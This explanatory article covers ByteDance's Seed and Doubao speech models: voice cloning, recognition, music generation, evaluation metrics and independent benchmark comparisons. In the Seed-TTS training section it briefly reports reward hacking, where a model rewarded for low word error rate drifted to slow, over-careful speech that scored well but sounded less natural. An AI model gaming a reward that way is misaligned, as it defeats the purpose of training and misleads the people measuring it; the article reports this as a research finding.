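# ByteDance's speech and audio models: Seed-TTS, Seed-ASR, Seed-Music and the Doubao voice

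## What ByteDance's speech models do and how speech quality is measured

ByteDance, the Beijing company that created TikTok, builds AI models for speech and other sound. Some turn recordings into text. Others read text aloud in a voice copied from a few seconds of audio, generate songs, interpret between languages or hold a live conversation in a phone app. ByteDance described the first generation in a series of technical papers in 2024 and has since released successors to several of those models.

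The research comes from Seed, the team for large AI models that ByteDance founded in 2023. Doubao is the company's AI assistant app in China and also its brand name for the models behind the app. ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine, sells access to these models, so the same technology can appear as "Seed" in a paper and as "Doubao" on Volcano Engine's price list.

The Doubao app is the most direct way for the public to use Seed's speech models. Users got a new voice-call model on its launch day, 20 January 2025, by updating the app to version 7.2.0, according to ByteDance's *Doubao Realtime Voice Model Is Available Upon Release! High EQ and IQ* (2025). ByteDance says that model's successor, Seeduplex, reaches "hundreds of millions of users". Other models provide features in Jianying, ByteDance's video editor, where users can add narration to a clip without recording it.

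Outside companies pay for access through an API, which lets their software send text to Volcano Engine and receive audio back. The Chinese news portal 凤凰网 reported in *AI配音也会“察言观色”了* (2026) that Seed TTS 3.0, the newest synthesis model, costs 20 US dollars per million characters. Volcano Engine estimates that this comes to about 0.035 yuan per minute of Chinese speech, which is roughly 30 US cents an hour. In *Doubao's "Listening" skills unboxing live!*, ByteDance lists corporate uses for its recognition technology, such as content moderation, meeting transcripts and subtitles.

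ByteDance wrote in *A Peek into the Technologies behind Seed-TTS* (2024) that parts of Seed-TTS, its 2024 speech synthesis system, had been in customer products for some time before the paper came out. The company was already selling the technology for synthesis and voice copying. So the papers describe closed, commercial systems, and most of the published test results come from the company that sells them.

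### Recognition, synthesis and copied voices

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns recorded speech into text, and speech synthesis, or text-to-speech (TTS), turns text into speech. One difficulty in synthesis is that the text doesn't specify much of how the speech should sound. For example, "you did well" can be spoken as praise, relief or sarcasm.

Timbre is the sound that identifies a voice; it lets you recognise a friend on the phone from a single hello. Prosody is the rhythm, stress and melody of speech. An actor reading two parts in an audiobook changes prosody a lot and timbre less. A convincing copy of someone's voice has to reproduce both. Older synthesis systems were weak on prosody, and the Seed-TTS team member in ByteDance's interview blamed a design that fixed the properties of each phoneme (the smallest unit of sound that can distinguish two words) in advance.

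To copy a particular voice, engineers used to train a model on hours of that person's speech. The conventional systems compared in *Seed-TTS* (Anastassiou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) were given roughly five hours per speaker. Zero-shot voice cloning skips this training. The model receives a new text and a short recording of the voice, called a reference clip, and speaks the text in that voice. The clips in the paper's main tests ran from 3 to 20 seconds. *Seed-TTS* calls the technique in-context learning, a term from language models, which can also continue a pattern in their input without retraining.

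### What a conversation loses on its way through text

The traditional voice assistant is a cascade of three models. A recognition model turns the user's speech into text, a language model writes an answer, and a synthesis model reads the answer aloud. Only text passes between them. Developers like this design because they can read and filter the text, and replace one model without changing the others.

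But someone who says "I'm fine" through tears and someone who says it cheerfully produce the same text, so the language model cannot answer them differently. The synthesis model then receives a reply with little indication of how to say it. Laughter and hesitation can be lost in the same way.

A cascade also adds delay. The language model needs a transcript before it can answer, and the synthesis model needs at least the beginning of the answer before it can produce speech. If each of the three stages took 400 milliseconds (an invented figure), the user would wait 1.2 seconds. Engineers can shorten the wait by overlapping the stages, but each still adds some delay. Volcano Engine cites both the accumulated delay and the lost information when promoting its own alternative, as 凤凰网 reported in *豆包实时音视频通话模型1.0 API上线* (2026). A seller's account of a rival design deserves some suspicion, but it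 is fairly clear how a cascade causes both problems.

The alternative is an end-to-end speech model, a single model that takes in speech and produces speech. One entered the Doubao app in January 2025, and ByteDance's *Doubao Realtime Voice Model* (2025) reports a delay of about 700 milliseconds for it. That figure excludes the added delay from a caller's network and phone. The model was half-duplex, meaning that it alternated between listening and speaking. Its replacement, Seeduplex, is full duplex, meaning that it can "listen while speaking" (Yicai Global, 2026).

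### Speech tokens, diffusion models and vocoders

A language model predicts the next item in a sequence, but a digital recording contains tens of thousands of numbers per second, which is too many to predict one by one in practice. Engineers therefore compress the sound into speech tokens, each of which stands for a short stretch of audio. One method uses a codebook, which is a numbered list of sound patterns. For each short frame of audio, the software finds the nearest pattern and records its number. *Seed-ASR* (2024), ByteDance's speech recognition paper, used labels of this kind to train the part of its model that processes sound. Tokens can also be continuous values instead of numbered entries. *Seed-TTS*, ByteDance's speech generation paper, tested both kinds and found that the choice of token design was crucial to the performance of the whole system. This makes sense because a later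 component has to generate any detail the tokens leave out.

A diffusion model generates data by removing noise. It is trained to recover real examples from copies with random noise mixed in. To generate something new, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise over several steps, guided by a description of the desired result. In speech synthesis, that description can be a sequence of tokens, and the diffusion model adds acoustic detail that the tokens lack.

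The output may still be a compact description of sound that a loudspeaker can't play. The vocoder turns it into an audible waveform. Seed-TTS uses all of these parts in sequence, with a language model generating the tokens. One variant skips the tokens and relies on diffusion.

### Releases from 2024 to 2026

| Date | Model | Function |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June 2024 | Seed-TTS | Synthesis and zero-shot voice cloning |
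| July 2024 | Seed-ASR | Recognition of Mandarin, Chinese dialects and other languages |
| 13 September 2024 | Seed-Music | Generation and editing of music and singing |
| 20 January 2025 | Doubao Realtime Voice | End-to-end spoken conversation |
| 24 July 2025 | Seed LiveInterpret 2.0 | Simultaneous interpreting in a copy of the speaker's voice |
| October 2025 | Doubao synthesis 2.0 and voice cloning 2.0 | More expressive synthesis and closer copies |
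| 5 December 2025 | Doubao recognition 2.0 | Recognition that can use images as context |
| 9 April 2026 | Seeduplex | Full-duplex spoken conversation |
| 23 June 2026 | Seed Audio 1.0 | Voices, sound effects and ambience in one recording |
| 5 August 2026 | SeedRealtime | Full-duplex conversation with live video |
| 30 November 2026 | Seed Audio 1.5 | Soundtracks from text, audio and video |
| 1 December 2026 | Seed TTS 3.0 | Synthesis and cloning with emotion tags |

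Most of these dates come from ByteDance's own pages, including its publication list (for Seed-TTS) and its *Speech* page (for Seed-Music and the interpreting model). The October 2025 pair appears in a timeline in 新浪财经's *字节、千问同日“亮剑”，语音大模型竞争向端侧迁移* (2026). The date for recognition 2.0 comes from a clumsily translated notice, *The bean bags release the speech recognition model 2.0* (2025), which renders "Doubao" as "bean bags".

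Seed Audio 1.0 has two launch dates. Volcano Engine opened it to invited developers on 23 June 2026, according to DoNews' *火山引擎发布豆包音频生成模型1.0*, and Seed formally released it on 20 July. Seed announced SeedRealtime on 5 August in ByteDance's *SeedRealtime Audio-Visual Full-Duplex LLM Released* (2026), but developers didn't get access until 19 November.

ByteDance's 2024 systems mostly did one job each, while several later ones combine jobs. Seed Audio 1.5 can generate dialogue, effects and music for a silent scene, up to six minutes at a time, according to ByteDance's *Introducing Seed Audio 1.5* (2026). ByteDance has also continued to develop plain speech synthesis. Seed TTS 3.0, its latest speech release as of early December 2026, offers more than 1,000 ready-made voices and over 100 languages, and can still clone a voice from a few seconds of audio, according to TechNode's *ByteDance launches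 Seed TTS 3.0 with more than 1,000 voices* (2026).

### Word error rate

Word error rate (WER) compares a transcript with the correct text. It adds up the wrong, missing and added words and divides by the number of words in the correct text:

WER = (wrong + missing + added) / words in the correct text

If a speaker says the ten-word sentence "please call my sister before the train leaves at noon" and the system returns "please call my sitter before train leaves at noon", one word is wrong and one is missing, so the WER is 2/10, or 20%. Added words also count as errors, so a very bad transcript can have a WER above 100%. For Chinese, which is written without spaces between words, researchers count characters instead.

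WER counts the two errors in the example equally, although losing "the" is harmless and replacing "sister" with "sitter" changes the meaning. ByteDance ran into a version of this problem during one stage of training described in *Seed-ASR*. The WER on a broad test set improved from 2.02% to 1.98%, but recall on a separate test of words that depend on context fell from 80.63% to 75.34%. The researchers switched to a weighted WER, in which mistakes on keywords count for more, and put contextual examples back into the training data. Recall then returned to 80.63%, with the unweighted WER at 1.94%.

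To measure WER for synthesis, researchers have a recognition model transcribe the synthetic speech and compare the transcript with the intended text. The score therefore includes the recogniser's own mistakes. In tests by Anastassiou and colleagues, recordings of real people scored 2.143% in English and 1.254% in Mandarin. Seed-TTS scored 2.249% and 1.115%, so its error rate in Mandarin was slightly lower than that of the human recordings.

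A low WER shows that synthetic speech is intelligible, at least to one particular recogniser, but it is poor evidence that the speech sounds human. Recognisers do best with clear, ordinary pronunciation, so a model can lower its WER by weakening an accent or toning down a performance that it should have copied. When the team used WER as part of a training reward, the model shifted towards slower, more carefully pronounced speech that sounded less natural.

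### Speaker similarity

Speaker similarity (SIM) scores how alike two voices are. A model trained to tell speakers apart converts each recording into a voice profile, a long list of numbers, and SIM is the cosine of the angle between the two lists when they are treated as arrows:

SIM = (A · B) / (length of A × length of B)

Real profiles have many numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. For the profiles (3, 4) and (4, 3), multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Each arrow has length 5, so dividing by the product of the lengths gives a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96. The profiles (3, 4) and (6, 8) point in the same direction and score 1, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at a right angle and score 0. SIM is mainly useful for comparing systems tested with the same profile model and the same clips. A SIM of 0.76 does not mean that the voices are 76%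 identical, or that 76% of listeners would mistake one for the other.

SIM can score a cloned voice as closer to a speaker than another real recording of that speaker. When Anastassiou and colleagues compared reference clips with other genuine recordings of the same people, the average SIM was 0.730 in English and 0.750 in Mandarin, while the clones scored 0.762 and 0.796. The likely reason is that a person's manner and the background vary between recordings, whereas the clone reproduces the particular clip it was given, which raises its SIM. Processing also affects the score. Passing the real English speech through the vocoder lowered its SIM from 0.730 to 0.702, even though the speakers were the same.

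### Comparative mean opinion score

The comparative mean opinion score (CMOS) comes from human listeners. In the Seed-TTS version, each listener hears the reference clip, then a synthetic and a real recording of the same text in random order. The listener rates which recording is closer to the reference in voice and expressiveness, from −2 to +2, with positive scores favouring the first of the two. The researchers then flip signs where necessary so that a positive score always favours the synthetic speech, and average the scores over all listeners and sentences.

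Suppose four people judge one pair. Two hear the synthetic version first and give −1 and 0. The other two hear the human version first and give +1 and −1, which become −1 and +1 when the signs are flipped. The average of the four scores is −0.25, a mild preference for the human. Anastassiou and colleagues treat a score within 0.1 of zero as insignificant. This is a rule of thumb from experience, and it isn't strict. If one listener in ten preferred the human by one point and the other nine heard no difference, the score would be −0.1.

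An average also hides disagreement, because a panel split evenly between +2 and −2 gets the same zero as a panel that hears no difference. More important for claims of human-like speech, listeners state a preference and are not asked which recording is synthetic. Someone could identify the synthetic voice every time and still rate the two recordings as equally close to the reference.

Outsiders cannot easily check the listening results either. ByteDance released the configuration of its test set for WER and SIM, which draws 1,000 English and 2,000 Mandarin samples from public collections. Researchers still use it, and *LoCA* (2026), a paper on training synthesis models, cites the set's software and data as accessed in October 2026. But the CMOS scores are based on 100 more expressive samples from an in-house collection, which ByteDance withheld for copyright reasons.

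## Generating speech and song from a short recording: Seed-TTS and Seed-Music

Suppose someone gives Seed-TTS an eight-second clip of a friend describing a holiday and asks for a new sentence, "the parcel arrives on Tuesday", in the friend's voice. The *Seed-TTS* paper describes the four components that the request passes through.

A tokenizer converts the clip into speech tokens. At 25 tokens per second (an invented rate), the clip would become 200 tokens. A language model receives these along with the words of the clip and the new sentence, and continues the sequence as though the friend had kept talking. It generates one token at a time, so the probability of the whole sequence is a product:

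P(s₁ … sₙ) = P(s₁ | text, clip) × P(s₂ | s₁, text, clip) × … × P(sₙ | s₁ … sₙ₋₁, text, clip)

Each s is a new speech token. The model continues a pattern that includes the friend's timbre and rhythm, so it can copy them without any training on that voice.

A diffusion model then adds the acoustic detail missing from the tokens, working from coarse to fine, and a separately trained vocoder produces the waveform.

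Seed-TTS was much larger than earlier synthesis models, so it took a lot of computation to run. For commercial use, the team changed the diffusion model to process speech piece by piece and with less computation. This and other changes cut the delay to 2.8% of the research version's and the computing time per second of audio to 13.2%. Listeners heard almost no difference between the two versions, with a CMOS of −0.02.

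### Three stages of training

In pre-training, the model learned from recordings of as many speakers and situations as the team could cover. Anastassiou and colleagues describe the data as orders of magnitude larger than that of any earlier synthesis system, but do not say how many hours it contains. BASE TTS, an earlier system they cite, used 100,000 hours, so "orders of magnitude larger", taken literally, would mean ten million hours or more.

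In one experiment, the team specialised the model by fine-tuning it on 20 hours of speech from five people. Listeners preferred the result to zero-shot copies of the same voices made from 20-second clips, with a comparative mean opinion score (CMOS) of +0.37. The researchers think fine-tuning captured finer habits, such as how a speaker pronounces the ends of sentences.

The team also fine-tuned the model to follow instructions about emotion. An automatic emotion recogniser correctly identified the emotion in 98% of the sentences meant to sound surprised, up from 22% without instructions, and in all of those meant to sound sad, up from 37%.

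The last stage is reinforcement learning, which scores the speech the model generates and adjusts the model to make high-scoring speech more likely. One version used WER and SIM as the score. On 400 sentences with difficult patterns such as repeated words and tongue twisters, WER fell from 7.585% to 6.423%. Some improvement was expected, because the training rewarded the same measures used in the test. Better evidence comes from the listening test, in which listeners preferred the new version in 44.1% of comparisons and the old one in 30.9%, with the rest tied.

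Rewarding a low WER also caused the drift towards slow, over-careful speech described earlier. This is reward hacking, where a model raises its score in a way that defeats the purpose of the training. Limiting it took careful tuning.

### Changing the voice but keeping the performance

Voice conversion changes the timbre of a recording but keeps the speaker's delivery. A film studio might use it to give an actor's line a different voice. It is difficult because speech tokens contain both timbre and prosody, so a model given these tokens tends to reproduce both.

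The Seed-TTS team used self-distillation, which means training a model on its own output:

1. Seed-TTS generates a sentence in voice A.
2. The team disturbs the speaker information in the diffusion model and generates the sentence again. The words and prosody stay the same, but the timbre changes to voice B.
3. The team retrains the diffusion model to reconstruct the voice-A version from the tokens of the voice-B version, plus a separate sample of timbre A.

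The tokens in step 3 carry the wrong timbre, so the model has to ignore that timbre and use the sample's instead. After this training, a user can supply a sample of a different voice and keep the original performance. In voice conversion, SIM with the target speaker rose from 0.491 to 0.753 in English and from 0.636 to 0.791 in Mandarin. HierSpeech++, the better of two open-source systems in the comparison, scored 0.387 in English.

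### A variant that relies on diffusion alone

The team also built a variant without speech tokens or a language model. Its diffusion model turns noise directly into the vocoder's input, guided by the text and the reference clip. The researchers set the total length in advance, and the model determines how long each sound lasts.

This variant scored higher on SIM than the main model and is well suited to editing. For example, it can replace "cat" with "dog" in a recording by regenerating only that part of the audio. But it produces a whole passage at once, while the main model can start playing speech before it has finished the sentence, so the main model is better for a live assistant.

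### Is the speech "virtually indistinguishable" from a human's?

That phrase comes from the abstract of *Seed-TTS*. The researchers tested the claim by comparing cloned voices with real recordings of the same people speaking the same text.

On the public test sets, Seed-TTS's voice clones came close to the human recordings on word error rate (WER) and scored higher on speaker similarity (SIM), but neither metric measures whether a listener would mistake a clone for a person.

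The listening test is more relevant. Seed-TTS had a CMOS of −0.07 in English and −0.08 in Mandarin against human recordings, which listeners slightly preferred. During development, the team gave the same test to several earlier systems, and all of them scored below −1. This large improvement is probably the most impressive result in the paper.

Listeners found the cloned speech about as close to the speaker's voice and expressiveness as a genuine recording, but nobody asked them which one was human, so the result supports a narrower claim than the abstract makes. The researchers also report neither the number of listeners nor a margin of error.

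Some of the paper's other results count against the stronger claim that zero-shot copies are indistinguishable from their speakers. Listeners clearly preferred the fine-tuned voices, but fine-tuning should have had little to improve if that claim were true. Where Seed-TTS did worst against human recordings, listeners noted that the real speakers varied their delivery more from sentence to sentence, while the clone kept to the prosody of its reference clip. Listeners would probably notice this over a chapter of an audiobook, though it is easy to miss in a single sentence.

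The team also trained two speech recognisers from scratch, one on 960 hours of real audiobook recordings and the other on a synthetic version of the same collection. On noisy test recordings, the recogniser trained on synthetic speech had a WER of 7.58%, against 5.98% for the one trained on real speech. The researchers suspect that Seed-TTS tends to remove background noise, which left the recogniser less able to handle it.

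Seed-TTS found unusual voices harder to copy. The team compared clones made from 15-second clips with conventional systems trained on about five hours of speech per person. Ten listeners judged 30 sentences for each speaker. For seven ordinary voices, they preferred Seed-TTS in 47.9% of samples, so the clones did about as well as the conventional systems. The conventional systems did better on three voices with strong accents or exaggerated styles, such as a high-pitched chipmunk character. A short clip may not contain the quirks that make such a voice recognisable.

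The researchers say Seed-TTS is also weak at singing and at handling clips with background music or heavy noise. When a clip had music behind the voice, the model sometimes left the music out.

### Seed-TTS-eval and the models of 2026

Other developers adopted ByteDance's public test set, now known as Seed-TTS-eval, as a shared benchmark. Its English samples come from Common Voice and its Mandarin samples from DiDiSpeech, two public speech collections. EvalScope, a public testing toolkit, includes the benchmark.

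The table below combines ByteDance's 2024 results with scores for other models from a model card reproduced on the site AlphaNeural. Lower WER and higher SIM are better.

| System | English WER (%) | English SIM | Mandarin WER (%) | Mandarin SIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human recordings | 2.143 | 0.730 | 1.254 | 0.750 |
| Seed-TTS | 2.249 | 0.762 | 1.115 | 0.796 |
| Seed-TTS, diffusion only | 1.733 | 0.790 | 1.178 | 0.809 |
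| Qwen3-TTS | 1.66 | 0.714 | 0.91 | 0.770 |
| VoxCPM2 | 1.84 | 0.753 | 0.97 | 0.795 |
| CosyVoice 3 | 2.02 | 0.718 | 1.16 | 0.780 |
| MOSS-TTS | 1.84 | 0.709 | 1.37 | 0.770 |

Qwen3-TTS, described in Hu, Zhu and colleagues' *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026), has a lower WER than the human recordings in both languages, as do VoxCPM2 and CosyVoice 3. None of the newer models in the table matches Seed-TTS on SIM, although PilotTTS has a Mandarin SIM of 0.862 in Wizwand's May 2026 ranking, *Zero-shot Speech Generation on Seed-TTS Eval zh (test)*.

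Small gaps between systems mean little, because the same model can score differently in different sources. CosyVoice 3 has an English WER of 2.02% in the table above but 2.24% in Wizwand's *Speech Synthesis on Seed-TTS-Eval en (test)*. Scoring software also varies, and one script on Hugging Face follows ByteDance's procedure for WER but uses a simpler voice profile for SIM. Wizwand ranks the diffusion-only Seed-TTS first in Mandarin with a WER of "0.0118", which looks like ByteDance's 1.178% entered as a fraction.

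Outsiders can run the benchmark, but not on the 2024 model, because ByteDance released only the test configuration. EvalScope includes settings for calling a later commercial model, seed-tts-2.0, through ByteDance's API. Paying customers can use these settings to test the later model, but not to confirm the results in the 2024 paper.

### Seed-Music

ByteDance built a separate family of models for singing and music, which Bai, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe in *Seed-Music*. These models represent a song in three ways, depending on the task.

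Seed-Music can make a song from lyrics and a description of its style. A language model generates audio tokens, which a diffusion model and a vocoder turn into stereo sound, much as in Seed-TTS. Playback can begin within three seconds of the request, according to the launch post, ByteDance Seed's *Seed-Music* (2024). Musicians can't read audio tokens, so they can't use them to find and correct individual notes.

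Seed-Music can therefore first write a lead sheet, a compact score that sets out a song's melody, harmony and structure. The system stores it as symbolic tokens, which record each note's pitch, length and position in the bar, and the speech sound that goes with it. A musician can change the melody or chords before the system produces any audio. But a lead sheet doesn't specify how a voice or guitar should sound, so the diffusion model has to supply those details. The team needed a larger diffusion model to match the quality of the audio-token system.

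To edit finished recordings, Seed-Music uses vocoder latents, the continuous values that the vocoder turns into sound. The system blanks out a passage, and a diffusion model fills the gap using the music on both sides and a revised lead sheet. In one of ByteDance Seed's examples, the edit changes the river in the sung lyric "handful of Yellow River water" to the Yangtze and keeps the melody and accompaniment intact.

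Seed-Music can also replace the singer's voice with the user's, copied from ten seconds of speech or song. This is harder than cloning speech because singing covers a much wider range of pitch. If the user's sample is out of tune, the system also has to copy the voice without copying the mistakes. Bai and colleagues report the best results when the two voices are similar, as with two men singing in English. Conversions between male and female voices, or between languages, often produced distortion and inconsistent pronunciation.

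These are descriptions of demonstrations, and the paper contains no scores to support them. The team computed WER from transcripts of the generated songs, used software to check genre and structure, and had musically trained listeners rate musicality, audio quality and how well each song followed the prompt. But it directed readers to audio samples instead of publishing the results, arguing that musicality is subjective and that music generation had no standard benchmark. Subjectivity is a weak reason to leave out the listeners' ratings, since a CMOS also measures subjective preference.

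The researchers don't name the recordings they trained on either. Music Business Worldwide's *ByteDance has been building an AI music beast* examined one of the in-house tools that the team used to label sections of its music, such as verses and choruses. ByteDance's 2022 study of that labeling technique used four public datasets, including one with annotations of 277 songs by the Beatles, Carole King, Michael Jackson and Queen.

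These annotations record facts about a song, such as where the chorus begins. Using them to develop a labelling tool doesn't show that Seed-Music was trained on the recordings, and Music Business Worldwide warns against drawing that conclusion. It is still unclear which recordings ByteDance did use.

Competitors have since built similar systems. Qwen-Music, described in *Qwen-Music Technical Report* (Xu et al., 2026), also combines a tokenizer, a language model and a component that renders the sound. It can generate complete songs and covers of existing ones.

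### Seed Audio 1.5 and Seed TTS 3.0

Seed-TTS struggled with background sound, which ByteDance's Seed Audio models generate deliberately. In ByteDance's own evaluation of Seed Audio 1.0, more than 90% of the output was usable in most scenarios, such as films and podcasts, according to 凤凰网's *字节跳动发布Seed Audio 1.0音频创作模型，多数场景音频可用率达90%以上* (2026). The figure is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as usable.

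Seed Audio 1.5 can also work from video, timing dialogue to mouth movements and sound effects to contact between objects. Creators can supply up to six audio clips as references. It can put a character's voice or a particular effect on its own track. If a slamming door drowns out a line, an editor can turn down the door without regenerating the scene. ByteDance has also added dubbing in more than 30 languages, which aims to preserve the original speaker's voice, breaths and laughter.

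Seed TTS 3.0 gives writers more control over how a text sounds. It has more than 80 tags for emotion, nonverbal sounds and vocal characteristics, whereas the published emotion tests of Seed-TTS covered four emotions. Writers put the tags in square brackets within the text, for example to add a pause or change the breathing (凤凰网, *火山引擎发布Seed TTS 3.0*, 2026).

The model offers two kinds of voice cloning. The quick version accepts a short, casual phone recording and processes it to reduce background noise. The premium version involves more training and is meant for audiobook narrators, branded characters and digital presenters. The extra training fits the 2024 finding that listeners preferred fine-tuned voices to zero-shot copies. According to TechNode, the model can also keep a speaker's voice when switching languages, so creators can use the same voice in every localised version of a video.

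## Recognising speech and holding a conversation: Seed-ASR and the Doubao voice call

Speech recognisers have trouble with names and technical terms, because many sound like more common words. ByteDance therefore built Seed-ASR around a large language model that had already learned from text which words are likely to appear together.

*Seed-ASR* describes a speech recognition system with three components. An audio encoder with nearly 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) produces a list of numbers for every 40 milliseconds of sound. A converter joins these lists in groups of four, which reduces ten seconds of speech from 250 lists to about 63, and puts them into a form that the language model can process. The language model, which has more than ten billion parameters, then writes the transcript. An app can also supply context, such as earlier messages or the names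 of the people in a meeting.

### How ByteDance trained Seed-ASR

ByteDance first trained the encoder on speech without transcripts, using 7.7 million hours for the Chinese version. The researchers hid parts of each recording and trained the encoder to predict the sound labels of the hidden parts from the rest. Larger encoders made fewer errors in later tests, and the team chose 2 billion parameters to balance accuracy against the amount of computation.

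The second stage, supervised fine-tuning, uses 562,000 hours of transcribed speech to train the encoder and converter to work with the language model. The language model stays unchanged so that it keeps what it learned from text.

In the third stage, context training, an in-house language model writes a plausible background text for each transcript, and Seed-ASR learns to transcribe the speech with that text as a guide. ByteDance tested this on conversations in which a name or other keyword is hard to recognise without the earlier dialogue. The share of these keywords that the model transcribed correctly (recall) rose from 61.26% to 80.63%.

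The last training stage, reinforcement learning with the weighted WER as its reward, brought smaller gains. For example, the error rate on speech that switches between languages fell from 6.07% to 5.65%.

### Combining the sound with the context

Context can also mislead a recogniser. If the earlier conversation mentions a colleague, the model may write that colleague's name when the speaker said something else. The researchers found that this kind of invention was a serious problem with ordinary decoding, the search for the most probable transcript. Seed-ASR therefore scores each candidate with the context and without it, and combines the two scores:

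P_joint = [a/(1+a)] P(y|x,c) + [1/(1+a)] P(y|x)

Here x is the sound, c is the context and y is the transcript. The number a sets the influence of the context. With a = 1, the two scores count equally.

Suppose a recogniser has to choose between three names, with these invented scores:

| Name | Score with context | Score from sound alone | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.425 |
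| B | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.325 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.01 | removed |

B fits the sound best, but the system picks A because A fits the sound fairly well and makes more sense in the conversation. The system removes C before calculating the joint scores because C hardly matches the sound.

C would have lost here anyway, with a joint score of 0.205. But if the context scores were 0.85 for C, 0.10 for A and 0.05 for B, C would have the highest joint score, 0.43, and the recogniser would write a name that nobody said. Removing C first prevents this. Seed-ASR applies the same procedure to one small piece of text at a time.

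This safeguard is weaker when the wrong name sounds like the right one. *Multimodal Conversational Context for LLM-Based ASR* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested two other speech models on 250 names and terms. In one test, the earlier transcript contained a similar-sounding mistake and the assistant's reply repeated it. Recall for one of them, Step-Audio-2-mini, fell from 67.2% without context to 52.8% with the faulty text. When the history contained the correct name, recall was 93.2%. Seed-ASR wasn't tested, but any recogniser that uses chat history could repeat its own mistakes in this way.

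### Accuracy in ByteDance's tests

*Seed-ASR* reports an average error rate of 2.98% on six public Chinese test sets. The best of three rival models had 3.96%, according to its developers' paper. Seed-ASR's error rate was much higher across 13 dialects, at 19.09%, or nearly one character in five.

ByteDance also compared the model with three human transcribers, who could replay the recordings and use a search engine. The team shuffled the transcripts and had them rated for intelligibility from 1 to 5. Seed-ASR averaged 4.86 and the humans 4.61. The gap was biggest for meetings (4.76 against 4.23), and the scores for voice search were almost equal. The result is impressive, but intelligibility ratings can miss errors, because a language model tends to write fluent text even when it gets a word wrong. The paper also doesn't identify the raters or say how many there were.

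The multilingual version of Seed-ASR made more errors than Universal-1, a commercial recogniser from AssemblyAI, on a public collection of French and Spanish audiobook recordings. Its error rates were 5.10% in French and 3.76% in Spanish, compared with 2.3% and 3.3% for Universal-1. On ByteDance's in-house recordings, Seed-ASR beat Google's and OpenAI's recognisers in both languages, but outsiders can't check those results.

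ByteDance also offers the technology for content moderation. If a moderation system searches transcripts for banned terms, a single recognition error could hide a violation or flag a harmless video. The published tests don't measure how often this happens.

### Tests of newer Doubao recognisers

*The bean bags release the speech recognition model 2.0* reports that Doubao recognition 2.0 has 20% higher overall keyword recall, but doesn't specify whether the gain is relative or in percentage points. The model can also use images, which could help it distinguish brand names that sound the same, for example if the user supplies a photo of the product.

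Competitors have published most of the outside tests of Doubao's recognisers. StepFun, a Chinese AI company, tested an earlier version in *Step-Audio 2 Technical Report* (2025). *FireRedASR2S* (2026), a paper on a rival recogniser, tested the commercial service in February 2026. Alibaba ran dialect tests for *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026) and again for *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026). The table shows the average error rates.

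| Source | Test | Doubao (%) | Competitor's own model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Step-Audio 2 Technical Report* | Six Chinese sets | 3.81 | 3.08 |
| *Step-Audio 2 Technical Report* | English sets | 6.17 | 3.14 |
| *FireRedASR2S* | Four Mandarin sets | 3.69 | 2.89 |
| *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* | 16 dialect sets | 16.77 | 9.40 |
| *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* | 11 dialect sets | 7.15 | 4.55 |

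Doubao lost to the tester's own model every time, as one would expect when competitors choose the tests and decide what to publish. It still beat other products in some tests, including the February 2026 one, where it made fewer errors on Mandarin than two Alibaba recognisers.

Dialect scores also depend on how the testers want dialect words written. For seven of the dialects in its September test, Alibaba expected a faithful transcript and penalised unwarranted conversion into standard Mandarin. A recogniser designed to produce standard Mandarin would lose points even if it recognised the words correctly. But this is unlikely to explain failures as large as Doubao's 64.63% error rate on speech from Wenzhou, against 14.22% for Alibaba's model.

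Tencent's *Hy ASR 3.0 Technical Report* (2026) specifies that it tested Doubao 2.0. Tencent's model had an average error rate of 4.64% in Chinese. The best model from another company, one of Alibaba's, had 4.77%, so Doubao 2.0 did no better than that. Together, these tests suggest that ByteDance's recogniser is competitive in Mandarin but no longer has the clear lead reported in 2024.

### The Doubao voice call

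Even a better speech recogniser passes only text to the rest of a voice assistant, so the speaker's tone of voice is lost. ByteDance designed Doubao Realtime Voice, launched in January 2025, to preserve it.

ByteDance trained the Doubao voice call model on sequences that mix speech and text, which can link a spoken sentence to its written form and let the model use knowledge from text in a spoken answer. The model accepts either speech or text and can reply in either. The team later used recorded and synthetic conversations, along with reinforcement learning, to balance useful answers with expressive delivery. ByteDance published much less detail about this model than about Seed-ASR, and its launch post gives neither the model's size nor the amount of training data.

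The delay of about 700 milliseconds, which ByteDance measured without the network, is short enough for a fairly natural exchange. It is unclear how much of an improvement this was. In August 2024, ByteDance advertised a service that combined separate recognition and synthesis models and could respond in under a second, but that was a best case, and ByteDance described it as end-to-end, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

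The larger change was in expression. In ByteDance's demonstrations, the model replies to an unhappy user in a comforting tone and switches between emotions on request. It also sings "Gong Xi Fa Cai", a Chinese New Year song, and imitates a well-known pair of comedy characters. The model learned some accents and dialects from its general training data, without specific training. ByteDance acknowledged that the model handled only a few Chinese dialects and had very limited support for other languages.

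### The comparison with GPT-4o

ByteDance asked 27 people aged 21 to 33, from ten cities, to compare the model with GPT-4o, then OpenAI's voice model. They produced more than 800 data points in Chinese across 270 groups of topics. Average satisfaction was 4.36 out of 5 for Doubao and 3.18 for GPT-4o. More than 30% of responses described GPT-4o as "too AI", compared with under 2% for Doubao.

ByteDance gives these last figures as percentages of testers, but that can't be right for a group of 27. One person is 3.7% of the group, so "under 2%" would mean nobody. The percentages probably refer to individual ratings.

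A gap of 1.18 points on a five-point scale is large, and I would expect it to survive a bigger sample of similar people.

Bias is a bigger concern than chance. ByteDance designed the test and recruited the testers, all but three of whom had used the Doubao app before. The launch post doesn't say which version and voice of GPT-4o the testers heard, in what order they tried the two models, or whether they knew which one they were talking to. It also doesn't describe the network connection, although a slow link to OpenAI's servers would have made GPT-4o seem less fluent.

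The sample also included no one over 33, and each participant supplied about 30 of the 800 data points, so the data carry less information than 800 separate opinions would. ByteDance designed its model mainly for Chinese, so a test in English could have turned out differently. The result is reasonable evidence that young Chinese speakers liked Doubao's voice in early 2025, but weak evidence that it was the better voice model in general.

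### Live translation in the speaker's own voice

Seed LiveInterpret 2.0 uses end-to-end speech modelling to interpret between Chinese and English. It translates while the speaker is still talking and copies the speaker's voice from the live audio, without a separate reference clip.

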